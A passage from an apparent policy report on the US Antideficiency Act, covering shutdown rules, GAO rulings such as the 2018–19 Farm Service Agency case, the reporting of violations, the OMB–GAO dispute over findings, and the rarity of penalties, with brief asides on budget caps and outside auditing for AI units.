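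Agencies probably changed their behavior because Civiletti warned that the Justice Department would strictly enforce the Act's criminal penalties against future willful violations. Congress had not changed the Act's wording, but an official who kept an office open in the expectation that Congress would approve funding now risked prison. Within a week the Federal Trade Commission closed temporarily, apparently the first agency to do so because of a budget dispute. That September, when Congress was clearly going to miss its deadline, employees did not know whether to report for work, GAO wrote the following year. Congress passed temporary funding a few hours after the new fiscal year began.

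The two opinions fit the statute's text well. The best objection is that Congress had approved past commitments so regularly that agencies could take its consent for granted. But the same was true of the nineteenth-century deficiency requests that the Act was meant to stop.

Reading the Antideficiency Act to require agencies to stop work when their funding lapses has had frequent consequences, because Congress usually passes appropriations late. Candreva (2019), in *The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150*, counts only four years since the budget reform of 1974 in which Congress enacted all its regular appropriations on time, most recently in 1997. In most years, Congress avoids a shutdown by passing a continuing resolution.

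### Why unpaid work has to stop too

The Antideficiency Act bans agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property (31 U.S.C. § 1342). Without this ban, the weather office could let 20 forecasters work without pay until Congress acted. If that took a month, the forecasters would then expect a month's wages, and Congress would find them as hard to refuse as the Indian Office's temporary workers in 1884. In 1980, the Comptroller General relied on the ban to rule out work by employees who hoped that Congress would pay them later.

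The Justice Department interprets the Act's ban on voluntary service as covering work that could lead to a later claim for payment. Agencies may still accept gratuitous service, which is work that someone has clearly agreed to do for nothing. They cannot accept it in a job whose salary is fixed by statute, because the worker could still claim the salary despite the agreement. If the law sets only a maximum salary, or lets the agency set the salary, the worker can agree to accept nothing. Members of Congress have fixed salaries, so they cannot waive their pay during a shutdown.

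Agencies have broken the ban by failing to get the agreement in writing. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2020 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2021) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency used unpaid reviewers who had not signed waivers, and that the Secret Service accepted help from a volunteer medical team at the 2014 United Nations General Assembly without an agreement. It also describes a Federal Emergency Management Agency employee who retired in April 2019 and kept working unpaid, without an agreement, on the agency's partnership with a military command. The summaries mention no claims for payment, but the agencies had no written agreements ruling them out.

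During a lapse the ban applies even to very small amounts of work. A chemist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission sent six work emails after signing a furlough notice, which placed the chemist on unpaid leave and prohibited work even as a volunteer. The commission valued the work at $79.70 and suspended the chemist for three days, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2021 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2022). In the same lapse, an Agriculture Department contracting specialist uploaded one document, and the department reported a violation of $11.03. An exception for small tasks would be hard to limit because much office work consists of them.

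Such cases are uncommon. Candreva found that voluntary services accounted for 5 percent of the 228 violations that agencies reported from fiscal 2006 to 2017.

### Deciding whether an activity can continue

An agency has to answer the following questions for each activity:

1. Does the agency have other current money that it may lawfully use, such as multi-year funds or fees? If so, the activity is exempt from the shutdown and can continue as usual.
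2. Does a law authorize the agency to commit money for the activity without an appropriation? If so, the activity is "excepted" and can continue.
3. Would stopping the activity imminently threaten human life or property? If so, the activity is also excepted.
4. If the answer to all three questions is no, the agency must stop, and may commit only what it needs to close the activity down in an orderly way.

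Employees doing exempt work get paid on time because the agency has money for it. Those doing excepted work earn their pay but have to wait for it. GAO told Congress in 2019 that an exception allows the agency to incur the debt but not to pay it until Congress provides the money.

A law that orders an agency to do something does not by itself authorize the agency to do it without money. Congress rarely gives explicit permission, although it lets the Defense Department sign contracts for food, fuel, clothing and medical supplies up to the current year's needs. The executive branch also relies on the Constitution and on court orders. It cites the Constitution, for example, when staff help the president consider a bill. The Justice Department normally asks judges to postpone civil cases during a funding lapse, but if a judge refuses, its lawyers treat the refusal as authority to keep working.

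Congress narrowed the emergency exception in 1990 by excluding regular government work unless stopping it would "imminently threaten" life or property. The Justice Department asks whether the activity is reasonably connected to safety or property, and whether delay would probably compromise either significantly. GAO adds that the property must belong to the government or be its responsibility.

Guarding federal prisoners before trial is an easy case. If the money for guards' pay has lapsed and the agency has no other funds, it can still keep the guards at work under the third question, because otherwise it would have to release dangerous prisoners or leave them without care.

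Congress funds Social Security retirement benefits permanently but limits the cost of administering them in annual appropriations. When that annual authority lapses, the government has money for the checks but not for the staff who process them. Attorney General Civiletti concluded that the staff could keep working, because Congress could not have intended beneficiaries to receive payments that nobody was allowed to send. GAO has not objected, partly because the practice is now well established.

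Tax refunds seem to raise the same problem, since Congress funds the refunds permanently but funds the staff who issue them year by year. But GAO concluded that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not issue refunds during the 2018–19 lapse, because the statutes did not clearly show that Congress wanted refunds to continue. The Justice Department would generally continue such payments unless the legislative history suggested that Congress wanted them to stop, so GAO and the department draw opposite conclusions when Congress has not addressed the matter.

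GAO's treatment of refunds is hard to reconcile with its tolerance of Social Security payments, unless it tolerates them out of respect for an old practice. But GAO's narrower rule better protects Congress's control, because the broad rule would let any program with permanent money keep its annually funded staff working. The executive branch has even applied the argument across agencies. During the 2025 shutdown, the National Archives kept publishing official documents for other agencies that were still allowed to operate, although GAO had found that the Archives broke the law by doing so in the 2018–19 lapse.

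The IRS also kept processing incoming tax payments in 2025, arguing that it had to protect them from loss. GAO had rejected this argument in 2019 because the IRS could keep the payments safe by locking them up. The two agencies disagree about what counts as "protection", and this determines whether a large office opens.

An exception covers only the activity that meets the test, not the same employee's other work. A Coast Guard contracting officer who was lawfully at work during a lapse signed five contract changes, worth $177,608.41, that did not qualify. The officer canceled them before the contractors had done anything, so the government owed nothing, but the Coast Guard still had to report a violation.

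The weather office needs the small allowance for closing down because some staff must secure its instruments and tell suppliers that it has closed, and it has no appropriation to pay them. A hard cap on an AI unit would need a similar allowance, so that the unit could save or hand over its work before it stopped.

### The Farm Service Agency in the 2018–19 lapse

The Farm Service Agency, part of the Agriculture Department, lends money to farmers and runs farm programs through county offices. Its appropriation for salaries and expenses lapsed from December 22, 2018, to January 25, 2019. Government Executive (2019) reported that during the lapse the Trump administration told agencies to continue various functions they would usually have suspended.

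The agency kept all its county offices open for the first week, then closed them. It recalled some staff on January 17 for particular tasks, and on January 24 it recalled all its employees, more than 9,700 people. The under secretary for farm production and conservation had ordered the return to work. The department defended every step, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2020) accepted only two of the seven activities in the table.

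| Activity | The department's justification | GAO's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping county offices open, December 22–28 | Unexpired money for county committees | Violation |
| Renewing public filings that protect the government's claim on collateral | Emergency protection of property | Lawful |
| Opening mail to find bankruptcy notices and other threats to collateral | Emergency protection of property | Lawful |
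| Issuing receipts that let growers remove cotton from warehouses | Emergency protection of property | Violation |
| Processing loan payments to produce tax reports | Emergency protection of property | Violation |
| Signing checks from the sale of collateral | Emergency protection of property | Violation |
| Running farm programs with all staff, from January 24 | Program money had not lapsed | Violation |

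The claim about the first week failed because the money was for a different purpose. Congress had provided money without a time limit only for the county committees, which are advisory boards of local farmers. The department could not use that money to run the county offices, even though the offices' money came from the same account.

For the emergency tasks, GAO asked whether property would suffer immediate damage if staff did nothing. The public filings generally expire after five years, and if one had expired during the lapse, the government could have lost its ability to enforce its claim on a borrower's collateral. A bankruptcy notice could also require a quick response. By contrast, cotton left in a warehouse would still be there when the lapse ended. GAO recognized that a delay might reduce its market value but did not count this as damage to the cotton. The agency could protect loan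 payments and checks by storing them securely, without processing or signing them.

The department also argued that holding up the cotton would lead growers to sue for compensation and would damage the government's full faith and credit. GAO replied that the department had not shown how a disrupted market or lawsuits would immediately damage that credit. This standard is demanding, but a looser one would cover almost any service whose delay costs somebody money.

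GAO did not object when some staff who had to be available for the two lawful tasks used their idle time to give borrowers information about paying off their loans. The agency already had to keep these staff at work, and the extra task did not interfere with the lawful ones. The Coast Guard officer's contract changes, in contrast, would have committed new money.

To justify recalling the entire staff, the department relied on the source of the program payments rather than the emergency exception. It argued that because the payments came from the Commodity Credit Corporation's borrowing authority, which had not lapsed, it had implied permission to employ the people who made them. GAO rejected this argument, as it had for tax refunds, because it found no sign in the relevant statutes that Congress had intended to give such permission. By then the recall had long since served its purpose, and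 the lapse had ended the day after the recall began.

GAO received the department's report of a $53,040,426 violation on January 16, 2025, almost six years after the lapse. By then, the department had revised the agency's shutdown plan to follow GAO's decision.

### What a shutdown costs

The 42-day shutdown of autumn 2025 was the longest full shutdown in US history. It began because Congress had not enacted any of the 12 regular appropriations for the new fiscal year.

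Furloughing employees during a shutdown does not save their wages, because Congress guaranteed in January 2019 that federal employees would receive back pay for any lapse. If the weather office spends $600,000 a year on wages and furloughs everyone for 42 days, it will later pay them about $69,000 for work they did not do, and the government will have lost six weeks of forecasts.

The guarantee of back pay has weakened one reason for the ban on unpaid work. The chemist who sent six emails would now receive back pay for those hours whether or not the chemist worked. The ban still keeps the office from operating without Congress's permission, but it no longer does much to protect Congress from wage claims, because Congress has already promised to pay those wages.

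A lapse also hurts employees, because they receive back pay only after it ends. Until then, both furloughed staff and those doing excepted work must pay rent and buy food without their wages. The back pay guarantee does not cover contractors' employees, who may lose the income altogether.

The farm case shows how a lapse can hurt people who don't work for the government or have any part in the budget dispute. A cotton grower who had repaid a loan could not remove the crop from the warehouse without a receipt from a closed office. A rancher who had sold cattle pledged as collateral could not cash the buyer's check until an agency employee signed it. Both still had to keep to the terms of their loans.

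People who sue the government may wait longer for their cases to be heard. In 1986 the federal courts expected to run short of money for jurors and suspended civil jury trials for several months. A federal appeals court held that the suspension violated the constitutional right to a civil jury trial. The judges could protect litigants because the Constitution guarantees that right, which it does not do for services such as issuing warehouse receipts.

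These costs put pressure on Congress and the president to agree, and on agencies to find ways to keep working. The Interior Department used park fees in 2019, and the Defense Department used research money for military pay in October 2025. Officials therefore use doubtful legal theories to avoid the rule partly because it is so strict.

### Automatic funding and Congress's control

Congress could end most shutdowns by providing money in advance for any future lapse. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, a bill introduced in the Congress that began in 2025, would automatically fund agencies at the previous year's rate, and under the same conditions, for successive two-week periods until Congress passed an appropriation. The bill would also restrict congressional travel and the consideration of unrelated business to keep pressure on members to finish their work.

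The case for such a law is strong on cost, because Congress already pays furloughed employees and the government would at least get their work in return. Farmers and litigants would no longer suffer from a dispute they cannot settle, and agencies would have less reason to stretch the emergency exception or take money from other accounts. The law would also fit the Comptroller General's 1980 view that Congress expected agencies to keep operating.

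Opponents can reply that automatic funding would weaken Congress's control over the president. Suppose Congress votes to cut a program from $100 million to $60 million, and the president vetoes the bill. Today the program's annual funding would lapse, so the president would have a reason to negotiate. Under automatic funding, the program would continue at a rate of $100 million a year until two-thirds of each house voted to override the veto. Parliament had similar difficulty controlling monarchs whose revenues lasted for a whole reign.

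Automatic funding would still limit how much agencies could spend and on what, but Congress could no longer end a program's annual funding by declining to renew it. The two-week periods would not restore that power, because they would renew automatically. The travel restrictions would put pressure on members of Congress but not on the president.

A narrower bill, the Shutdown Fairness Act, would provide money during a lapse only to pay employees and contractors. Since this would largely mean paying federal employees sooner the wages Congress has already promised them, Congress would give up less control than by funding whole programs. The bill might not help the cotton grower if their local office stayed closed.

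Congress could also fund programs automatically at a reduced rate, such as 80 percent of the previous year's. In the example above, the president could keep the program going by vetoing the cut, but at $80 million instead of $100 million. Offices could stay open and both sides would have some reason to reach an agreement, though members who wanted deeper cuts could get part of what they wanted by refusing to pass a budget.

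## Finding and reporting a breach

An unlawful order usually looks like a lawful one. The supplier delivers and the Treasury pays, so if the earlier checks miss the problem, someone has to search the records for it afterward. This is usually the agency that broke the law, and Congress also relies on that agency to report what it finds.

### How violations come to light

Some violations are found in routine reviews. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a check of purchase cards found $1,263.47 of clothing with the agency's logo, which its appropriation could not pay for, GAO reports. A quarterly financial review at the Treasury found three violations in a fund for war claims from Guam, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2022 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2023). The Interagency Council on Homelessness learned that it had overspent in fiscal 2013 when it reconciled its expenses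 after the year ended. One employee handled its finances alongside other work, and some of its card bills had arrived months late.

These reviews are less useful when staff misunderstand the law. A fund at the Department of Homeland Security had a negative balance at the Treasury in July 2010, and again from March 2016 to August 2019. The department assumed in its procedures that a negative balance was lawful if others owed the fund enough to cover it. It discovered the violation only when it reviewed the policy itself, according to GAO.

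Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, find other cases. They contributed to three of the nine reports in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2019 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2020). The Defense Department's inspector general found that the military had bought boots with foreign components and that a contractor running a store for the Navy had stocked foreign goods. The inspector general found that both practices broke a law on military purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found that an office there had paid for software from the wrong account.

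An inspector general's office can also break the law. During a routine audit of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, GAO found that its inspector general's office had kept working through the 2018–19 lapse. The office's own appropriation had lapsed, so it used the deposit insurance fund instead. It had shut down in earlier lapses.

Members of Congress can ask GAO for a legal decision, and GAO asks the agency for its views before ruling. Senator Hagerty wrote to GAO about the Disinformation Governance Board on May 5, 2022, ten weeks after the secretary of homeland security signed its charter, and the Department of Homeland Security replied on August 26, according to GAO. Agencies do not always reply. When GAO ruled in November 2026 on the emergency money that the president had designated in March 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development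 had not answered, and the Justice Department and NASA had left the answer to OMB.

Agencies sometimes discover a breach because someone asks about their spending. In 2016 a Senate committee employee asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement for an inventory of the materials and work in its director's renovated suite. The agency then discovered that it had spent $90,736.87 without giving Congress the required notice. A ruling on one agency can also expose violations at another. After GAO ruled in 2018 that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's uncapped leases were unlawful, the Department of Homeland Security checked its own leases and found that the Coast Guard had been signing similar ones since 1974.

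GAO's compilations for fiscal 2019 to 2025 summarize 82 reports. In at least 16 of them, GAO, an inspector general or congressional staff helped uncover or establish the violation. Most of the other summaries omit how the violation was discovered, but the agencies presumably found many of these violations themselves.

### From suspicion to report

Once an official is found to have violated the Act, the agency head must immediately report to the president and Congress what happened and what the agency has done about it. OMB's *Section 145—Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025) explains how executive agencies should make this report.

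Suppose an accountant at the weather office finds in November that an official ordered a $4,000 rain gauge in March, when the office had only $3,000 left to commit. The report would go through these steps:

1. The office investigates, and its lawyers consider whether the order broke the law. If they suspect that the official acted knowingly and willfully, the office must send its information to the Justice Department.
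2. The office consults its contact at OMB and drafts letters to the president, each house of Congress and the Comptroller General, with a covering letter to OMB's director.
3. OMB reviews the whole package. The office may not send any of the other letters until OMB clears it.
4. The agency head sends the president's letter through OMB and the others separately. GAO's copy must go out on the same day as the reports to the president and Congress.

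The letter to the president must include:

- the account, and the amount, date and type of each violation
- the main cause
- the position of each person responsible, with any statement they make about extenuating circumstances
- any discipline, and whether the agency thinks the violation was knowing and willful
- any relevant report by the inspector general or the agency's lawyers
- whether the agency's fund-control system is adequate, and what it has done to prevent another violation.

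The letters to Congress and GAO should match the letter to the President in substance, and the agency must explain any differences. In the rain gauge example, the letter would have to explain why nobody noticed in March that the office was $1,000 short.

OMB's review can catch mistakes and contradictions, but it also lets the president's budget office delay a report to Congress. On March 6, 2015, the day before it expected to close, a small federal office that coordinated Alaskan natural gas projects reported in a letter that it had committed $210,000 without an apportionment. OMB sent the letter to GAO on November 8, 2018, more than three and a half years later.

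GAO receives copies of agencies' violation reports because Congress amended the Act in December 2004. In a committee report that year, the Senate Appropriations Committee told GAO to set up a central collection. GAO publishes a summary of each violation report but does not audit the facts or give an opinion on the agency's remedy. It does ask agencies about some apparent errors. For example, it asked the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board whether the board had cited the right section of the Act, and the board confirmed that it had not.

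### Reported violations, fiscal 2019 to 2025

The years in this table are those in which GAO recorded the reports, and the totals add up the amounts that agencies stated.

| Fiscal year | Reports | Reports without an amount | Total | Largest report | Largest report's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 1 | $53.4 million | Treasury, $36.0 million | 67% |
| 2020 | 13 | 4 | $1.60 billion | Agriculture, $1.54 billion | 97% |
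| 2021 | 17 | 3 | $2.57 billion | Veterans Affairs, $1.09 billion | 42% |
| 2022 | 10 | 1 | $98.5 million | Veterans Affairs, $21.1 million | 21% |
| 2023 | 15 | 0 | $227.8 million | Office of Personnel Management, $194.3 million | 85% |
| 2024 | 9 | 1 | $46.7 million | Agriculture, $23.8 million | 51% |
| 2025 | 9 | 0 | $6.00 billion | Export-Import Bank, $4.88 billion | 81% |

The seven years add up to about $10.6 billion, and five of the 82 reports account for 86 percent of it. Besides the Export-Import Bank's loan and the Agriculture Department's $951 million of unapportioned receipts, they are:

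- Agriculture's $1.54 billion in the fiscal 2020 compilation, which arose because staff underestimated the cost of a program that compensates farmers for lost revenue
- Veterans Affairs' $1.09 billion for state veterans' homes, which it charged to the wrong medical account
- the General Services Administration's $690 million, which arose because other agencies ordered more through it than it had expected.

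In four of the five cases, the agency exceeded an apportionment. A year's total therefore depends heavily on whether one large program failed to get the right apportionment from OMB, so it is a poor measure of how well agencies stayed within the money Congress provided.

The types of violation are more evenly spread. According to GAO's covering letters, 23 of the 73 reports from fiscal 2020 to 2025 involved spending that breached a statutory restriction. Apportionment cases are prominent in some years, with five in fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2021, six of the 17 reports concerned work during a lapse in appropriations.

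The number of reports is also an inconsistent measure. In fiscal 2023, GAO counted a single HUD report describing seven violations as seven reports, and it counted two Justice Department violations as two. Agencies made only eight submissions that year, which would be the lowest figure in the table if GAO had counted submissions instead. Yet in fiscal 2022, GAO counted the Treasury's three Guam violations as one report.

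Agencies also measure the amounts of their violations differently. The Environmental Protection Agency spent $57,407.09 on its administrator's office, including a soundproof booth, and reported only the $52,407.09 above the $5,000 limit. The National Science Foundation reported the whole cost of its director's equipment. The smallest violation in the seven years was 36 cents. HUD committed $17,464,951,417, the rounded figure in its apportionment for one purpose, but a footnote set the exact amount at $17,464,951,416.64.

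A low count of reported violations could mean that agencies obeyed the law or that nobody found the violations. Candreva counted 228 reported violations from fiscal 2006 to 2017, an average of 19 a year, compared with just under 12 reports a year since fiscal 2019. Agencies may have become more careful, they may be looking less hard, or Candreva and GAO may have counted differently. To find out, somebody outside the agencies would need to examine a random sample of accounts, including ones where nobody suspects a problem. AI units that reported their own overspending would need the same outside check.

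### How long Congress waits

GAO gives the following dates for the nine reports of fiscal 2025. Where an agency gave only fiscal years, the lags run from the first and last days of that period.

| Agency | Date of violation | Reported to GAO | Years from first date | Years from last date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department | September 25, 2017 | October 7, 2024 | 7.0 | 7.0 | $498,095 |
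| Board of Veterans' Appeals | March 2023–June 2024 | November 27, 2024 | 1.7 | 0.4 | $372,876 |
| National Science Foundation | Fiscal 2020–2022 | November 29, 2024 | 5.2 | 2.2 | $38,667 |
| Army National Guard | Fiscal 2021–2022 | January 15, 2025 | 4.3 | 2.3 | $102,000,000 |
| Farm Service Agency | December 22, 2018–January 25, 2019 | January 16, 2025 | 6.1 | 6.0 | $53,040,426 |
| Agriculture Department, unapportioned receipts | Fiscal 2018–2024 | January 17, 2025 | 7.3 | 0.3 | $951,406,711 |
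| Agriculture Department, vehicle tracking | September 29, 2021 | January 17, 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | $2,556,031 |
| Export-Import Bank | September 26, 2019 | January 22, 2025 | 5.3 | 5.3 | $4,884,000,000 |
| Defense Acquisition University | Fiscal 2019–2022 | August 25, 2025 | 6.9 | 2.9 | $4,875,205 |

Even measured from the last date, three reports took more than five years, and the median was 2.9 years. Three House elections took place before Congress heard about the Labor Department's grants.

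Five of the nine reports reached GAO between January 15 and January 22, 2025, around the change of administration on January 20. Only one more arrived in the remaining eight months of the fiscal year. Departing officials may have wanted to finish old cases, which would suggest that some reports could have gone out sooner.

These lags do not necessarily break the rule on reporting "immediately", because that duty begins only when someone determines that a violation has occurred. An agency that has not finished investigating can say it has nothing to report yet. But some agencies were slow to report even after they had an answer. The Agriculture Department's lawyers concluded in April 2018 that one of its offices had unlawfully hosted a private association's website for free, but GAO did not receive the report until October 2019. The department reported the Farm Service Agency's shutdown work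 about four and a half years after GAO ruled on it.

A quick report can contain mistakes. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board learned in November 2021 that an inspector general was examining furniture it had bought for its chairman's office, and it reported a violation of $4,690.38 less than five months later. GAO reports that the board corrected the figure to $16,761 in 2024. Agencies could avoid most of this trade-off between speed and accuracy by sending Congress a short notice as soon as they suspect a violation and the full facts later.

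### Detection at the Defense Department

The Defense Department receives roughly half the money in Congress's annual appropriations but accounts for only 13 of the 82 reports and about $246 million, or 2 percent, of the reported amounts. The far smaller Agriculture Department made 15 reports. The fiscal 2023 compilation contains no reports from the Defense Department.

The Defense Department is probably not that much better at obeying the law. It failed every department-wide financial audit from the first, for fiscal 2018, through fiscal 2024, because auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge its accounts. A failed audit does not show that anyone overspent, but it does mean that nobody can rely on the department's accounts to show that its officials stayed within their limits. OMB requires an agency reporting a violation to state whether it received a clean audit opinion for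 the year in question.

A check of account balances would not reveal several of the department's reported violations. The Navy built training facilities with money meant for operations and equipment, and over several years it converted a barge with maintenance money when it should have used shipbuilding money. To find such a violation, an investigator has to know how the military used the money as well as which account it came from.

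Investigations add to the delay. The department's case numbers appear to begin with the year it opened each case, and its reports reached GAO roughly one to three years later. Many of the violations were already old. In October 2018, the Navy reported case 16-01, in which the Marine Corps had partly paid for a building at Camp Pendleton from the wrong appropriation in fiscal 2006.

The department's reports are a poor measure of how often it breaks the law. Alleged violations in the Army multiplied in the 1970s, probably because its auditors had started looking for them.

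### Must an agency report a violation it denies?

For decades, OMB told agencies to report any violation that GAO found, even if they disagreed with GAO, and to explain their position in the report. GAO (2019) traces this instruction from 1987 to 2018. On June 28, 2019, OMB began requiring agencies to report such a violation only if "the agency, in consultation with OMB, agrees that a violation has occurred".

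That September, GAO told agencies' lawyers that it would keep notifying Congress itself and would point out an agency's failure to report. Patrick Leahy and Nita Lowey, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees, also objected. They wrote that the change let agencies "withhold relevant information from Congressional oversight", according to Roll Call's *Democrats* (2019).

OMB's general counsel, Mark Paoletta, cited a 2005 Justice Department opinion to argue that an agency has to report a violation only if it finds the violation itself. He added that Congress was free to ask for an agency's views on a GAO decision (Government Executive, *White House Tells Agencies They Can Ignore Legal Decisions on Spending Violations*, 2019).

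In fiscal 2020 GAO told Congress about four violations that agencies had not reported. OMB had told GAO that it did not plan to report one of them, which GAO had identified in December 2019. But the FDIC, the National Archives and the Agriculture Department each reported a violation that GAO had found, even though they denied that it had occurred.

Paoletta's argument has some merit. The Act requires the agency head to report violations, and GAO cannot bind the executive branch to its view of what counts as one. An agency that sincerely believes it obeyed the law can say it has no violation to report. However, OMB's old instruction only required agencies to tell Congress what had happened and explain any disagreement with GAO. It is hard to see how that threatened the executive branch's independence.

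Congress still learns of the violation if GAO reports it, but it may not learn facts that only the agency has, such as the amount spent. In one case GAO found that the Agriculture Department had unlawfully used a speech and a press release to urge people to lobby Congress, and told the department to work out the cost, which was $68.47. For the Farm Service Agency's shutdown work, the department eventually reported an amount of $53 million. GAO has pointed out that its notice to Congress does not replace the agency's report.

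OMB went further in its 2025 circular, which says an agency should now send any GAO finding of a violation to OMB, which will "work with the agency to determine whether a violation has, in fact, occurred". OMB also told agencies not to ask GAO for decisions on appropriations, even informally, and to coordinate their correspondence with GAO through OMB. This closes off one way violations have come to light. For example, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board asked GAO about its ten-year headquarters lease, and GAO found a violation that the board reported as $6.5 million.

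Under the same circular, if OMB suspects a violation and asks for an investigation that finds one, an agency head who disagrees must still report to the president, Congress and GAO and explain the agency's position. OMB withdrew essentially the same rule for GAO's findings in 2019, but it evidently considers the rule workable, since it kept it for its own suspicions.

OMB and GAO have not settled the dispute. In March 2026 OMB questioned GAO's authority again, this time in guidance on agencies' internal controls, according to Nextgov's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026). GAO still tells agencies that they must report violations GAO finds.

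GAO's November 2026 decision on the emergency money shows the weakness of OMB's procedure. The Justice Department, HUD and NASA are supposed to send the decision to OMB, which will help determine whether they broke the law by spending the money. But OMB's director had told the president the money would be available immediately, so OMB would be judging its own advice.

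## Penalties and who can impose them

Officials who violate the Act, even by honest mistake, are subject to discipline by their agency, up to suspension without pay or removal from office. A violation is a crime if the official acted knowingly and willfully. The U.S. Code's *Criminal penalty* (2014) sets the maximum at a $5,000 fine, two years in prison, or both, for exceeding an appropriation or accepting unlawful voluntary services. The Code sets the same maximum for exceeding an apportionment or allotment.

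Most federal budget rules have no penalty. *The Antideficiency Act*, a primer from the center-right policy institute American Action Forum, gives the example of the president's annual budget, which is due by the first Monday in February. Presidents routinely submit it late without penalty.

### Punishing the official instead of the agency

Suppose the weather office overspends by $50,000 and the government fines it the same amount. The office would have to pay from its appropriation, so the money would go back to the Treasury and the public would get fewer forecasts. The official who signed the orders would lose nothing. If the office had already spent everything, it would have to ask Congress for more money to pay the fine, which is the problem the Act was meant to prevent.

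A personal penalty gives the official a reason to check the balance before signing and to refuse an improper order. Because the Act covers anyone who makes or authorizes the spending, a subordinate can warn an impatient director that they could both go to prison. Congress cannot supervise every contract signing, so it helps if someone present faces a personal penalty.

Punishing an official does not recover the money or make the agency give up what it bought. The maximum fine does not grow with the violation, and for the Export-Import Bank's $4.884 billion violation it would have been about a millionth of the amount. Prison or dismissal would matter much more to most officials. The agency also has to identify someone to punish, which is hard when a mistake passes through several offices. An AI unit has no job or liberty to lose, so these penalties could only apply to the people responsible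 for it.

### What happens to officials in practice

Congress added criminal penalties in 1905, but no one is known to have been prosecuted in the 121 years since. Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* reports that discipline is also rare. Most violations are inadvertent, and agencies usually respond by correcting their accounts and mildly reprimanding the official.

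The table shows how agencies dealt with five of the nine violations they reported in fiscal 2025, according to GAO.

| Violation | Amount | Official held responsible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army National Guard bonuses | $102 million | Former assistant director for personnel | Verbal counseling |
| Agriculture Department, unapportioned receipts | $951 million | Two former finance officials | Both had left |
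| Agriculture Department, vehicle tracking | $2.6 million | Contracting officer | Had left |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals, back pay | $372,876 | Former budget chief | Had left |
| Labor Department grants | $498,095 | Nobody identified | No discipline |

In the vehicle tracking case, staff bought software and devices for a fleet without the written approval that Congress required for technology projects above $25,000. The agency did not find that anyone had acted knowingly or willfully in any of these five cases.

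Slow reporting helps explain why so many of the responsible officials had left. It also affects prosecution, because the government generally has five years to bring charges for a federal crime. Three of the nine reports reached GAO more than five years after the violation ended. A prosecutor who first learned of those cases from the reports would have been too late to bring charges, even if an official had broken the law on purpose.

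Discipline was also uncommon in earlier years. American Action Forum counted eight employees, including a naval officer, whom agencies suspended or removed over roughly ten years from 2005. Agencies made 197 reports in that period, about 25 for every such penalty. At least one of the eight lost their federal job, for helping to plan a controversial conference at the General Services Administration. Several other officials retired before their agencies could punish them.

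The severity of punishment has had little to do with the amount of money involved. NASA spent $1.6 billion before OMB apportioned it, and one employee received a letter of counseling. A Consumer Product Safety Commission chemist was suspended for three days over emails worth $79.70. The chemist had signed a notice forbidding the work, so the fault was easy to assign. Large violations often result from a misunderstanding shared by a whole budget office. Punishing clear disobedience more severely than a shared mistake is fair, but it means that the people responsible for the largest violations may receive only light punishment.

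### Whether the threat deters officials

A penalty that nobody has imposed could still deter violations if officials fear it. American Action Forum believes the possibility of prosecution improves compliance. It cites a 1988 law review article by Kate Stith and the testimony of an Internal Revenue Service employee, who said that because the Act carries criminal penalties, "we take it very seriously". This is weak evidence, because one employee cannot speak for the whole government and anyone testifying about an agency's conduct has a reason to say the agency takes the law seriously.

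Better evidence comes from 1980, when the Federal Trade Commission closed within a week of Attorney General Civiletti's warning about prosecutions. However, in the same opinion he concluded that most work during a lapse was illegal, and some officials might have sent their staff home for that reason alone.

Pasachoff (2024), in *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes*, judges that the Act has been "generally successful" against the problems that first led Congress to pass it. Agencies no longer routinely spend a year's money in a few months. But the criminal penalty may explain little of this improvement, because agencies also have to spread their spending over the year at a pace OMB sets.

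The absence of prosecutions does not show whether the threat of prosecution deters violations. Officials could be too frightened to break the law deliberately, or prosecutors could be uninterested. The threat cannot directly prevent mistakes, since an official who thinks there is enough money has no reason to fear prosecution, but it may prevent some indirectly by encouraging agencies to train staff and check balances.

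In October 2025, the Interior Department announced that it would again use recreation fees to keep parks open, despite GAO's warning that a repeat would count as a knowing and willful violation. The officials involved had little reason to expect criminal charges, because the administration that approved the plan also controlled the prosecutors.

The threat therefore probably has some effect on a budget officer deciding alone whether to sign. It has much less effect when the officer's superiors, the agency's lawyers and OMB all say the spending is lawful. Their advice would also make it harder for a prosecutor to prove the officer knowingly broke the law.

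### Who can act when the president orders the spending

The officials who normally impose the Act's penalties work for the president, even when the president ordered the unlawful spending. David Super, a Georgetown law professor who has been general counsel of the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, told Roll Call that prosecution and discipline both depend on agencies under the White House's "strict political control".

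The Justice Department would have to reject the president's reading of the law and then prosecute officials for following it. The department may also have broken the law, since GAO found that it was one of three agencies that had unlawfully spent emergency money.

Agency heads can discipline their staff, but the president can dismiss most agency heads. An agency head who punished an employee for carrying out the president's order would also have to explain why the agency had passed the order on. In the past, agency heads were more useful as a check before the money was spent. *The Power of Purse III* (2026) describes how agencies used to resist White House instructions that would anger Congress, sometimes by sending a cabinet member to argue with the president. This depended on officials willing to argue and a president willing to listen.

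GAO is outside the president's control, but it can only investigate and report. The Constitution makes it difficult for Congress to give GAO more power. Congress's 1985 deficit law originally had GAO's comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It reasoned that because Congress can remove the comptroller general, that official is an officer of Congress and cannot carry out the laws.

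Under this ruling, Congress probably could not authorize GAO to freeze an agency's account or prosecute an official. Congress could give up its power to remove the comptroller general, but the courts might then treat the office as part of the executive branch and let the president fire the comptroller general. Congress therefore has trouble creating an enforcer that is independent of the president and able to stop a payment. Democracy Journal's *Revive Congress's Fiscal Watchdog* points out that when the Defense Department used research money for military pay in 2025, nobody with legal authority could block the payment.

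### The limits of lawsuits

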